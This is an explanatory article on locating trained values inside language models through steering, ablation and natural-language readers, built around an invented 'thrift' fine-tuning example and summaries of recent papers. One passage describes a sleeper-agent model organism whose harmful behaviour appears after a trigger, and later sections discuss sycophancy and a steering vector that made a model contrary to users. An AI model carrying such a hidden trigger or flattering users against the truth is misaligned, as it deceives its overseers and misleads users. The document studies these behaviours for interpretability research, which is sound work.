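# Where a trained value sits inside a language model, and whether steering, ablation and natural-language readers agree

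## What it means to locate a trained value in a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This training produces tendencies that persist across conversations, such as being cautious or leaving decisions to the user. These tendencies are stored somewhere in the model's billions of numbers rather than written into the program as rules. Anyone who has the model's file can read and change those numbers, so researchers can try to find out which ones matter for a given tendency. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its output.

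In steering, researchers add something to the model's internal activity and watch whether the tendency appears. In ablation, they remove something and watch whether the tendency disappears. They can also use a natural-language reader, a second language model that describes the activity in words. These three methods may not locate the value in the same place, and testing whether they do requires more precise definitions of "value" and "where" than we use in ordinary speech.

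### Values show in choices

A trained value is a model's tendency, created or strengthened by training, to favour some outcomes over others across many topics and wordings. This definition deliberately refers only to behaviour, because a definition that mentioned the model's internals would assume what the search for the value is meant to find.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. It defines a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model settles on a response, and it infers values from patterns in the responses. The researchers had a language model label 308,210 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models in which the answer called for judgement, and they identified 3,307 distinct values. "Transparency" appeared across many contexts, while "healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately when people wanted relationship advice.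 It is unclear whether a label like "healthy boundaries" marks a value that the model seldom has occasion to express or just a common thing to say about relationships.

Choices that require giving something up are a better test. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) treats values as priorities that decide a case when two principles conflict. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose from menus of investments, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. Every model was risk averse, some much more than others, and the models ranked the investments consistently. That ranking stayed fairly stable when an option moved to a different place in the menu or a plainly worse third investment was added, but either change could affect how strongly a model favoured an option, which matters most when two options are nearly level.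 *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) goes further and describes a model's preference as a probability distribution that moves with the context around a centre fixed by the weights. On that view, a single answer is one sample from the distribution, so scoring a preference requires many answers.

Several other things are easily mistaken for a value. One is a topic, since a model can discuss saving money without preferring it. Another is a style, such as short, plain sentences. The most troublesome is a single habit, especially refusing. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a project from the MATS research training programme, examined a test made of 43,960 user queries, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values. For some values, such as respect for intellectual property, the top-scoring answers were consistently refusals. Among twelve leading models, many had value rankings that correlated strongly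 with how much refusal each value involved, positively for the Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. When the team rewrote the test with queries that do not provoke refusals, changes in the models' values still tracked refusal somewhat, though less. Someone who used the original test to locate respect for intellectual property inside a model might well find the mechanism for refusal instead.

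"Value" can also mean expected future reward, as it does in reinforcement learning. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for value in this sense, as a model's running estimate of whether its current approach will succeed, which is different from favouring an outcome.

### An invented case: thrift

Suppose a team takes an open model with 32 layers and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on a few hundred short exchanges, all about clothes and cooking, in which the assistant favours the cheaper option. To find out whether the model has learned thrift in general or only preferences about clothes and cooking, the team writes 20 questions on other subjects, such as whether to repair an old bicycle or buy a lighter one, or whether to take a slow bus or a taxi. The thrifty option always has some drawback, because a model could choose an option that was cheaper and better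 in every other way without valuing thrift. The thrifty option comes first in ten questions and second in the other ten. In a few questions it involves spending money now, for instance on insulating a loft, so that the team doesn't mistake a habit of advising against purchases for thrift.

The score is the number of thrifty picks out of 20. The original model scores 9 and the tuned model scores 17. With only 20 picks, a model choosing at random would often score two above or below 10, so a later drop from 17 to 15 could easily be chance, while a drop to 8 would be strong evidence of a real change.

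Researchers have run real experiments of this kind. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the targets closely. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give preset weights to the attributes of an option, and the weights they inferred from the models' decisions correlated with the targets at .84 and .87. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a close match at extreme targets does not show that a test can tell nearby intermediate weights apart. The same caution applies to the thrift score, so 17 out of 20 is decent evidence that the tuned model favours thrift but poor evidence of how much.

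The thrifty model is an example of what researchers call a model organism, a model they deliberately train to have a known trait so that they can check a method's results against it. They can't do this check for a value that a commercial model picked up by accident, because they don't know beforehand what the value is.

### The parts of a model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and any set of numbers the model computes along the way goes by the name of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the residual stream as a plain sum. After three layers, leaving out a rescaling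 step, it comes to

h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, each *a* is what a layer's attention adds and each *m* is what its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds. Attention consists of many heads side by side, and a head brings in information from other tokens. The MLP works on one token at a time. Its units are neurons, and each neuron, when active, writes its own fixed vector into the stream at a greater or lesser strength. Because the total is a sum, an experimenter can drop one term or slip in another and let the rest of the model run on.

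A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so most researchers work with directions instead. A direction is a vector of length one that they take to represent a concept, and how far an activation extends along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers usually find a direction by averaging the activations on examples that show the value and subtracting the average on examples that do not. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

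A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict a label, such as "this answer is thrifty". A good probe shows that the information is present at that point, but not whether the model uses it. It may not even identify a single direction. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model organism with a harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024. The experimenters built a detector from questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered both yes and no. When they compared a prompt containing the trigger with one that lacked it, the prompt with the trigger scored higher more than 99% of the time. Their explanation was that the two sets of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector therefore works well as an alarm but reveals very little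 about which direction carries the behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds directions without labeled data. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions, and each entry is called a feature. People name a feature by looking at the text that activates it, so a name such as "thrift" is a guess until someone intervenes on the feature.

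Training changes weights, the fixed numbers that determine what heads and neurons do. With a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only a small added piece, the product of two thin matrices, beside each weight matrix it targets. An adapter and a steering direction can come from the same examples, but "where is the value?" would have a different kind of answer for each. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) pairs a response that strongly expresses a value with one that does not, and uses such pairs both to compute vectors that are added to the activations and to train adapters.

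### Three meanings of "where"

One way to locate a trained value is to give a layer and a token position, such as layer 20 at the last token of the question. This alone is not very informative, because nearly everything the model has computed about the question may be passing through that point at once.

A direction in activation space is more specific than an address. An address holds thousands of numbers, and the direction is the one line through that space along which thrift varies. But a direction may capture only part of how the model represents a value. Experimenters found a direction that increases or decreases refusal, for example, but Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show it is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

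The last meaning of locating a value is finding the heads, neurons or weights that write its direction into the residual stream. In the thrifty model, one could test which of the adapter's matrices contribute to that direction, and these might be many layers earlier than the layer where thrift is easiest to detect.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, studied ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence and power. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, they computed a direction for each value at each layer, then searched the MLPs for its writers, the neurons whose output vectors align most closely with it. They did this once with an empty system prompt, to capture the values the model had learned in training, and once with an instruction to hold the value. The two directions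 overlapped at every layer but were not identical. The part specific to the instructed direction made the model more compliant with instructions in general, even in translation tasks. Someone who looks for a trained value by telling a model to be thrifty will therefore find a direction that is partly for following instructions.

The clearest demonstration that different meanings of "locate" can lead to different parts of a model involves a skill rather than a value. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a base Llama model with its instruction-tuned version on tasks such as answering entirely in capital letters. They computed a vector for each task and added it to the base model at one layer after another, which restored the most performance in the middle-to-late layers. They then copied the activations of single components from the tuned model into the base model,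 and on the capital-letters task heads in the middle layers stood out. When they copied the weights of single components instead, neurons in the shallow layers scored highest. There was little overlap between the components identified by the two kinds of copying.

Sun and colleagues argue that these three results, which seem to conflict, each pick up a different stage: shallow neurons start the signal, middle heads gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text. Some of their further tests support this. Knocking out a few of the middle heads wrecked performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it, as expected if they relay a signal they don't create. The shallow neurons had larger effects in both tests. When the researchers traced back from the top twenty heads to the neurons that feed them, the match with the neurons from the weight-copying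 was loose, at about 35% overall and between 25% and 51% across six tasks. Both kinds of copying are also judged by how far the base model moves towards the task vector, and the six tasks are the ones for which that vector worked well enough to use. The account of stages is therefore plausible for these tasks, but the results don't establish that it holds for values.

To localise a value is to claim that some sites, directions or components carry it more than others do. The claim needs a comparison, since disturbing any large enough part of a network will change something. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, accepts a localisation claim only after comparing the chosen components with random sets of the same size. Barez and colleagues point out that large models also hold the same information in several places, so a component with a strong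 effect may still account for only a small part of how the model carries the value.

### What each method tests

Once we have identified a site, we can ask three questions about it: whether adding something there is enough to produce the value, whether the value depends on something there, and whether anyone can describe what is there in words.

Steering provides evidence about sufficiency. Barez and colleagues call a component sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Steering does not meet this strict definition, because the rest of the model is still running and may contribute most of the computation behind the behaviour. It shows that this vector, at this layer and this strength, causes an otherwise ordinary model to make thrifty choices.

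Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears when the component is removed. A site can pass the steering test but fail this one if the model has another route to the same choice. A site can also pass this test but fail the steering test. In the instruction-following study, the model needed the middle heads, but they could not restore the skill on their own.

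Unlike steering and ablation, a natural-language reader describes the model without changing it. If it produces the word "thrift" from the activations at layer 20, something in those activations probably made that description possible. As with a probe, this doesn't show whether the model's choices depend on it. If the reader doesn't mention thrift, the value could still be present. Barez and colleagues note recent work suggesting that some of what networks compute may have no faithful description in human language.

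For the thrifty model, the team could record the answers in a grid. All three methods work on the residual stream at the last token of the question, to keep the columns comparable. Steering starts from the original model, because the tuned one is already thrifty and has little room to become thriftier. Ablation starts from the tuned model.

| Layer | Steering the original model: thrifty choices, up from 9 of 20? | Ablating in the tuned model: thrifty choices, down from 17 of 20? | Reader on the tuned model: does the description mention thrift? |
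|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | | |
| 12 | | | |
| 20 | | | |
| 28 | | | |

The grid's rows cover only one meaning of "where", the layer. The grid doesn't show the direction, which the team chooses before filling in the first two columns. A poor choice could leave both columns looking empty at a layer that strongly represents thrift. The grid also doesn't show the weights. If the adapter made its change in layer 3, every cell from layer 4 upwards might be filled, and nothing in the grid would show that the change was made in layer 3.

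## What steering experiments show about location

A steering experiment starts with contrast examples. For thrift, the team writes 100 new questions about spending and gives each one two answers of similar length and tone, one that picks the cheaper option and one that picks the dearer. They run the tuned model on all 200 texts and record the residual stream at the last token of each text, at every layer they want to test. At each layer they then subtract one average from the other:

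m = (average activation on the thrifty texts) − (average activation on the costly texts)

This is the mean-difference vector, and dividing it by its own length gives a direction d. Next the team asks the original model a question and changes its activation h at the question's last token to

h′ = h + c·‖h‖·d

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and c is the strength. With c = 0.2, the team adds a vector one-fifth as long as the activation, and the remaining layers run on the result as usual. Many papers call this method contrastive activation addition (CAA).

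The team can't know in advance which layer and strength will work, so they try four of each on 40 practice questions. They then take the best strength at each layer and run it once on the 20 test questions. Without steering, the original model makes 19 thrifty choices out of 40 in practice and 9 out of 20 on the test. Invented results might look like this:

| Layer | c = 0.1 (of 40) | c = 0.2 (of 40) | c = 0.4 (of 40) | c = 0.8 (of 40) | Test questions at the layer's best strength (of 20) |
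|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 20 | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 21 | 25 | 28 | 12 | 13 |
| 20 | 24 | 33 | 27 | 8 | 16 |
| 28 | 22 | 28 | 24 | 5 | 14 |

At the highest strength the model mostly repeats itself, and the scores collapse because the team counts an unreadable answer as a failure. In the last column, steering does nothing at layer 4 and works best at layer 20. The peak is weak evidence for layer 20 in particular, since 20 questions are too few to distinguish a score of 16 from a score of 14. The team has found that steering works somewhere in the upper half of the network, and perhaps a little lower.

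### Choosing the strength and the layer

The formula includes ‖h‖ because the same push can be large relative to the activations at one layer and small at another. Suppose activations have a length of 10 at layer 4 and 125 at layer 28. A push of length 5 is then 50% of the activation's length at layer 4 and 4% at layer 28, so a sweep across layers with this fixed push would partly measure the length of the activations.

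The practice questions keep a lucky choice of setting from inflating the reported score. If each of the sixteen combinations of layer and strength answered 40 questions by independent coin flips, the best would typically get 25 or 26 right. A team that picked its best setting and reported the score on the same questions would be reporting some of that luck as an effect.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured how much these choices matter. They steered 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, towards concepts (Paris, Einstein, a piano, freedom) rather than values. They computed the steering vector for Paris by averaging the activations on a few sentences about the city and subtracting the average on neutral sentences. Their main score was how much steering raised the probability of Paris-related words relative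 to Tokyo-related words.

They also ran a cruder pipeline, with an unscaled vector, one fixed layer and strength, and the probability of a single first token as the score. On this pipeline, larger models in the Qwen3 family seemed easier to steer, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as if steerability emerged with size. But the unscaled vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length across models, with no clear relation to size, so the models were steered at different relative strengths. Correcting any one of the vector's scaling, the score, or the fixed layer and strength removed the trend. With all three corrected, the estimated effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate real trend is still possible.

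With scaled doses, the effect of steering peaked at low or middling strengths, then fell as stronger steering damaged the model's output. At c = 0.2, steering towards Paris made Llama-3.1-8B put the Eiffel Tower into an otherwise fluent story about a woman's morning coffee, and at c = 0.35 the model wrote "Parisian" over and over.

Wu and colleagues then counted how many concepts passed all their controls: the concept's own direction had to make its words more likely, the paired concept's direction had to reverse the effect, and random directions had to do neither. With a hand-picked layer two-thirds of the way up, the pass rates in five Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, were 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. When they chose the layer and steering strength using some concepts and tested the others, the rates were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The two sets of rates are not quite comparable,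 because the first seem to come from only eight concepts, so a single concept could change a rate by an eighth, while the second come from 24. The steering effect was significantly positive at every size, up to 72 billion parameters.

The selected depth for all five of these Qwen3 models was about 0.8, which would be around layer 26 of 32. This was the deepest of the three options (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), so the best layer may be deeper still. A separate sweep of four models, up to a depth of 0.9, also found the largest effects late in the network. This depth may not apply to values. In Qwen3-8B, objects such as a piano had an average effect of 20.4, compared with 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom and justice, which are the closest to values in the set.

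### Side effects and control directions

Steering that makes the model worse at reasoning could also make it thriftier, for instance because it no longer predicts that the slow bus will arrive too late for the train. So the team needs to set a limit on side effects before they see the thrift scores.

*Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early test of this kind from Anthropic, steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics. The model kept most of its accuracy on general knowledge questions at steering strengths between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. Even within it, steering one feature affected other topics. Turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias raised a measure of age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the immigration feature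 itself. A general knowledge test would not have detected either side effect, so the thrift team should also test neighbouring values, such as caution or care for the environment.

Two pushes of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, compared pushes at equal disturbance. They measured this side effect as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. For every direction they tested, they adjusted the strength until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour they were trying to change.

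At that dose they steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The CAA vector moved the score by 4.23 and its opposite moved it by −3.90, so not just any disturbance would have helped. Random directions produced an average of 1.12, or 26.5% of the full effect, which makes them a fairer baseline than zero for a steering result. None of the 320 random directions matched the CAA vector's effect.

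Beating random directions is a fairly weak test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one being tested. Luo and colleagues also tried directions that were partly aligned with the CAA vector. They measured alignment by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 produced 73% of the effect, although only about 9% of their squared length lies along the CAA vector. This result comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and it pools directions built in different ways, but it suggests that a vector can steer well when it is only partly aligned with the direction that matters most.

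They also tested whether the vector had made the model contrary. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user is wrong and a matching one in which the user is right. When the user was wrong, steering improved both scores in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. When the user was right, it lowered the score in three of the four combinations of model and score. This would happen if the model had learned to oppose the user rather than to care about the truth. The thrift questions in which the cheaper choice means spending money now provide a similar check.

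A row in the thrift table that shows no effect also needs a check. The last step of the *STEERCHECK* protocol is to insert directions with a known degree of alignment and measure how much alignment the test can detect. Without this step, the 9 out of 20 at layer 4 could mean either that no direction there steers thrift or that the test was too weak to find one.

### Steering towards an answer letter

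Many steering studies score the probability that the model assigns to an answer letter, because this is precise and takes little compute. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found that the vector may control the letter itself. They built their vectors from questions about behaviour in social situations, where A meant the behaviour was taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters stood for.

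Suppose a vector is meant to move the model's answer from "taboo" to "expected", and the options are relabelled so that A means expected, B taboo and C normal. Steering should now favour A if the vector encodes the judgement, but C if it encodes the letter that used to mean "expected". Under this relabelling, pooled over three such contrasts and four models, steering moved the score by 3.00 towards the old letters and 0.33 away from the intended meanings. Steering favoured the old letters over the intended meanings under all five relabellings.

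The effect depended on depth. With the vectors matched for length across layers, the old letters had no advantage over the meanings halfway up the network, but a clear one at 75% and 87.5% of the depth, close to the layers chosen by held-out selection in the Qwen3 models. Late layers are close to the output, so steering there can favour a particular word or letter without changing much of the reasoning behind it. A sweep scored on answer letters could therefore peak late for reasons largely unrelated to the value.

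Gao and colleagues also split each vector into a small part that strongly affects the choice between letters and the remainder. The small part had 15.4% of the squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder had 84.6% of the squared length and kept 1.0%.

The pattern has exceptions. In a fuller test that also changed the order of the options and the type of label, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meanings more than the labels. On another dataset of moral judgements, the pooled results followed the meanings every time. The researchers steered at middle layers for that dataset, so depth may partly explain the result.

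A vector can also affect free-text answers differently from multiple-choice scores. In tests of published vectors on two Llama-2 models, the sycophancy vector moved the multiple-choice score slightly the wrong way (−0.48) but clearly increased sycophancy in free text, while a refusal vector did well on multiple choice without increasing refusals in free text. The thrift team should therefore have the model answer in its own words, and have people or a second model judge which option it recommends.

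### Where the vector comes from

The layer sweep varies where the team adds the vector, but the result also depends on where they collected the activations used to build it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and varied only the text and token positions that supplied the activations. They steered three models towards mentioning things like cats or coffee, adopting a style, refusing, or talking nonsense, and a judge model scored the free-text answers.

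Steering vectors worked best when taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before the model had answered. These succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over finished answers that displayed the behaviour. Each figure is the best result from a sweep, so both are probably too high, but every source had the same sweep. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful activations are those in which the model is about to produce the behaviour.

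The thrift team took its vector from the last token of a question followed by an answer, a combination that succeeded only 24.8% of the time in these experiments. Prompts that tell the model to be thrifty and stop before the answer would probably give a stronger vector, but part of it would be a direction for following instructions, which Han and colleagues found when comparing instructed values with trained ones. The prompts that produce the strongest steering vector may therefore not provide the best evidence about a trained value. If layer 12 looks weak in the sweep, the cause may be a poor vector for that layer.

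### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a strong, well-controlled result may not single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short mathematical argument. For a small push αv, the change in the model's output scores is roughly αJv, where J is the matrix of slopes that relates activations at this layer to the output. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the output, then Jv₀ = 0, and

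J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

A steering vector v is non-identifiable when we can't tell from the model's output whether the model uses v or a different vector with the same effect. This happens whenever we can add any amount of some nonzero vector v₀ to v without changing its effect.

Adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as politeness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B made little difference to the text, as judged by automatic classifiers. Mean-difference vectors and vectors computed by a different method also received similar classifier scores, even though the cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

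The argument is sound for small pushes, but the experiments support it less well than they seem to. The researchers estimated the ineffective directions from how activations vary across prompts, and did not confirm that those directions leave the output unchanged. For formality in Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector shifted the output scores almost as far as steering had (40.9 against 43.7), so the classifiers were missing real changes. Two vectors that both steer weakly would also get similar scores, which might explain how two nearly opposite vectors could look equivalent. In the sycophancy experiment, reversing the vector reversed the effect, which makes it hard to believe that direction matters so little. A more cautious reading of the two studies is that many directions within a broad range will steer a model about equally well.

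### Whether value vectors fit together

If several vectors steer equally well, we can look for another way to tell them apart. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses relations between values. Schwartz's theory arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. The paper uses a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, so the predicted similarity between two values k steps apart is cos(18° × k).

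They built about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer expressing a value and a neutral answer, and sampled 200 per value. They computed a vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, and measured the cosine between every pair. They then used a rank correlation to check whether the pairs, ranked by cosine, followed the order the theory predicts. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

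Some of the methods they tested use the difference between activations on the two kinds of answer. CAA adds that difference directly, SAS works with sparse-autoencoder features, SphericalSteer rotates the activation without changing its length, and ODESteer moves it in small steps. Other methods, including OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, fit the vector to make the desired answers more likely.

| Method | Rank correlation, Qwen3.5-9B base model | After instruction tuning |
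|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 |

The output-fitted vectors steered towards their target values about as well as the activation-based ones, but showed no significant sign of the circle. Steering towards one value with the activation-based vectors tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones in the model's answers, but steering with the output-fitted vectors mostly didn't. So a vector can shift the answers about one value without capturing the relations to other values that make that value recognisable.

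Even the best match with the theory is moderate. We also can't infer from it which layer is best for steering, because Abootorabi and colleagues chose the layer where the two kinds of answer were easiest to tell apart. The base model's vectors fit the human circle more closely than the instruction-tuned model's, although the base model has had none of the later training on which answers are better. The vectors may therefore partly reflect what the model knows about human values from reading, rather than what it favours.

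### A lever in a model without the value

The same doubt applies to the thrift table. Steering raised the number of thrifty choices from 9 to 16 in the original model, which was never trained in thrift. That model had already learned about saving money from ordinary text, and the team used this knowledge to change its choices. The result shows that steering at layer 20 can increase thrifty choices. It doesn't show that the tuned model's own thrift is carried there, because the steering works even in a model without the trained value.

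Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, directly compared steering with a model's natural activity. They gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, and made a second prompt with the answers shuffled so that the examples no longer showed the task. Adding a steering vector at one layer while the model processed the shuffled prompt restored 54% of the lost performance in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model, relative to copying in the activations from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one.

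But the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts at that layer. When the researchers shrank them to the natural size, the effect fell below 2%. Copying the natural activation from the correct prompt at that layer alone also did almost nothing, even though the longer vectors worked there. The researchers tested one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, and changed only the last token's activation. The natural information could therefore have been spread over other tokens or layers.

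The thrift team can make a similar comparison. If activations at layer 20 have a length of 50, a push with c = 0.2 has a length of 10. Suppose fine-tuning moved the activation by only 1 along the same direction on the same questions. The push would then be ten times as large as the change from training, so successful steering would be weak evidence about how the tuned model chooses the cheaper option.

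Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to solve a puzzle by writing down the current state after each move, then edited part of that state in the model's activations without changing the written text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model's next step followed the edited state 80% and 91% of the time. When they changed the upcoming move, the next step changed to match, so the model was applying the puzzle's rules to the edited state.

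To test for thrift, the team could apply the push and then swap the prices, so that buying a lighter bicycle becomes cheaper than repairing the old one. The model should change its recommendation if the push made it compute with thrift, but stick to the old bicycle if the push only favours repairing things. Even if the push passes this test, the team has only steered a model that lacks the trained value. To learn whether the tuned model's thrift depends on layer 20, they have to remove something from the tuned model.

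## What ablation experiments show about location

The team can remove a direction from the tuned model's activations, replace the output of a head or neuron, or undo part of the change that fine-tuning made to the weights. Each method tests a different kind of location. After each ablation, the team counts how many of the tuned model's 17 thrifty choices remain.

### Projecting out a direction

To remove a direction d from an activation h, the team subtracts the part of h that lies along d:

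h′ = h − (h·d)d

The dot product h·d multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Because d has length one, this gives how far h extends along d. Take h = (1, 3, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then h·d = 0.6 + 2.4 + 0 = 3, the part along d is (1.8, 2.4, 0), and

h′ = (1, 3, 2) − (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6, 2)

Nothing is left along d, since h′·d = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Researchers call this operation projecting out d.

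Zero along d doesn't necessarily mean "no trained thrift". Suppose that at layer 20 the tuned model's activations extend 3 along the thrift direction on average, and the original model's extend 2 on the same questions. Fine-tuning added only 1, but projecting out d removes all 3, including whatever the original model used d for. A narrower removal resets the activation to the original model's level:

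h′ = h − (h·d − 2)d

For the vector above, this gives (0.4, 2.2, 2). The team should also project d out of the original model and test whether it can still identify the cheaper of two options. If it can't, the direction carries information about prices as well as any preference for low ones.

### One layer or every layer

Projecting out d after layer 20 removes what the first 20 layers wrote along d, but layers 21 to 32 can write along d again. They may use a copy of the information in another direction, or information from earlier tokens, which attention can still read. If the projection takes the activation along d from 3 to 0 and later layers add back 2.5, the model's choices will probably change little. So thrift may have been present at a layer even if removing d there has little effect.

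Projecting out d after every layer, at every token, prevents this. Any component can still write along d, but the projection erases the result before the next layer reads it. If the thrift score falls, it depended on d at some layer, but the experiment doesn't show which one, because the team projected out d at all of them. The experiment also assumes that d means the same thing throughout the network. The team could instead use each layer's own mean-difference vector, but would then be testing a family of directions.

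Removing the direction over ranges of layers gives some information about depth. Invented results might look like this:

| Layers where the team projects out d | Thrifty choices (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| 20 only | 15 |
| 1–19 | 16 |
| 20–32 | 10 |
| 1–32 | 9 |

The drops to 15 and 16 could easily be chance, but the drops to 10 and 9 probably aren't. The model seems to use d somewhere at or above layer 20, and the upper layers can write d even if it was never present in the lower ones. A team that ablated d only at layer 20 would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

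### What to compare a drop with

A model that could no longer follow the questions but still named one of the options would also score 10 out of 20. The team therefore needs to test unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic and general knowledge, with the ablation in place. The question about which option costs less also helps, because a model that has lost only its thrift should still answer it correctly.

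Projecting out a random direction is too weak a control because it removes much less of the activation than projecting out the thrift direction does. In a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.017 with any given activation. If the activation has length 50, projecting out the random direction removes a piece about 0.8 long, compared with 3 for the thrift direction. For an equal-size control, the team should subtract a piece of length 3 along the random direction. A stricter control would match the thrift ablation's effect on neutral text, as *STEERCHECK* does for steering.

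For heads and neurons, the equivalent control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components, preferably from the same layers. On all six of their instruction-following tasks, Sun and colleagues knocked out randomly selected heads and neurons for comparison with the ones their methods had picked.

### Choosing a replacement value

The team can also replace the output of a single head or neuron. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts, and resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on another input. When experimenters choose that other input to differ in one particular respect, they usually call the method activation patching.

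These replacements can have very different effects on the same component. Zero may be a value the component never takes in ordinary use, and a resampled value brings in whatever else was different about the other text. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They take a pair of inputs that differ in a single respect and record a neuron's activation on each. If m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the input's own, then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

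λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its own value, at λ = −1 it takes the value it would have on the partner, and at λ = 0 it takes the midpoint of the two.

Suppose a thrift neuron has an activation of 3 on one question and 1 on its partner, where the prices are swapped. Here m = 2 and Δ = −2. Zero ablation gives λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which is well past the partner's value, so the team has pushed the neuron towards extravagance rather than just silencing it. Mean ablation with an average of 2 gives λ = 0, as intended. But on another pair, with activations of 2.4 and 2.0, the same average gives λ = 2(2.2 − 2)/(−0.4) = −1, a complete swap. The activations determine λ, so it differs from question to question.

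The team can instead choose the doses, for example 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, test each on every pair, and see whether thrift falls steadily as the dose decreases. A steady fall is better evidence than a single low score, which might come from one dose that disrupts the rest of the model.

### Self-repair

After an ablation, other components sometimes make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. A small drop in performance may therefore hide a large contribution from the removed component. Researchers first saw this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Ann and Tom came in, and Tom gave the key to", where the next word should be "Ann". Some attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and when experimenters removed those heads, others seemed to take over. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a later study by Rushing and Nanda concluded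 that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues think it does have one. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in one fact. In each model they found one or two neurons, the "core", that carried much of the verdict. Giving these neurons their partner's values removed 53% to 57% of the models' total margin between the right and wrong answers. They then varied the dose on the core and measured how much each of 81 later directions, such as individual neurons, contributed to the verdict. For most of them, the contribution E followed a straight line:

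E(λ) = own + γλ

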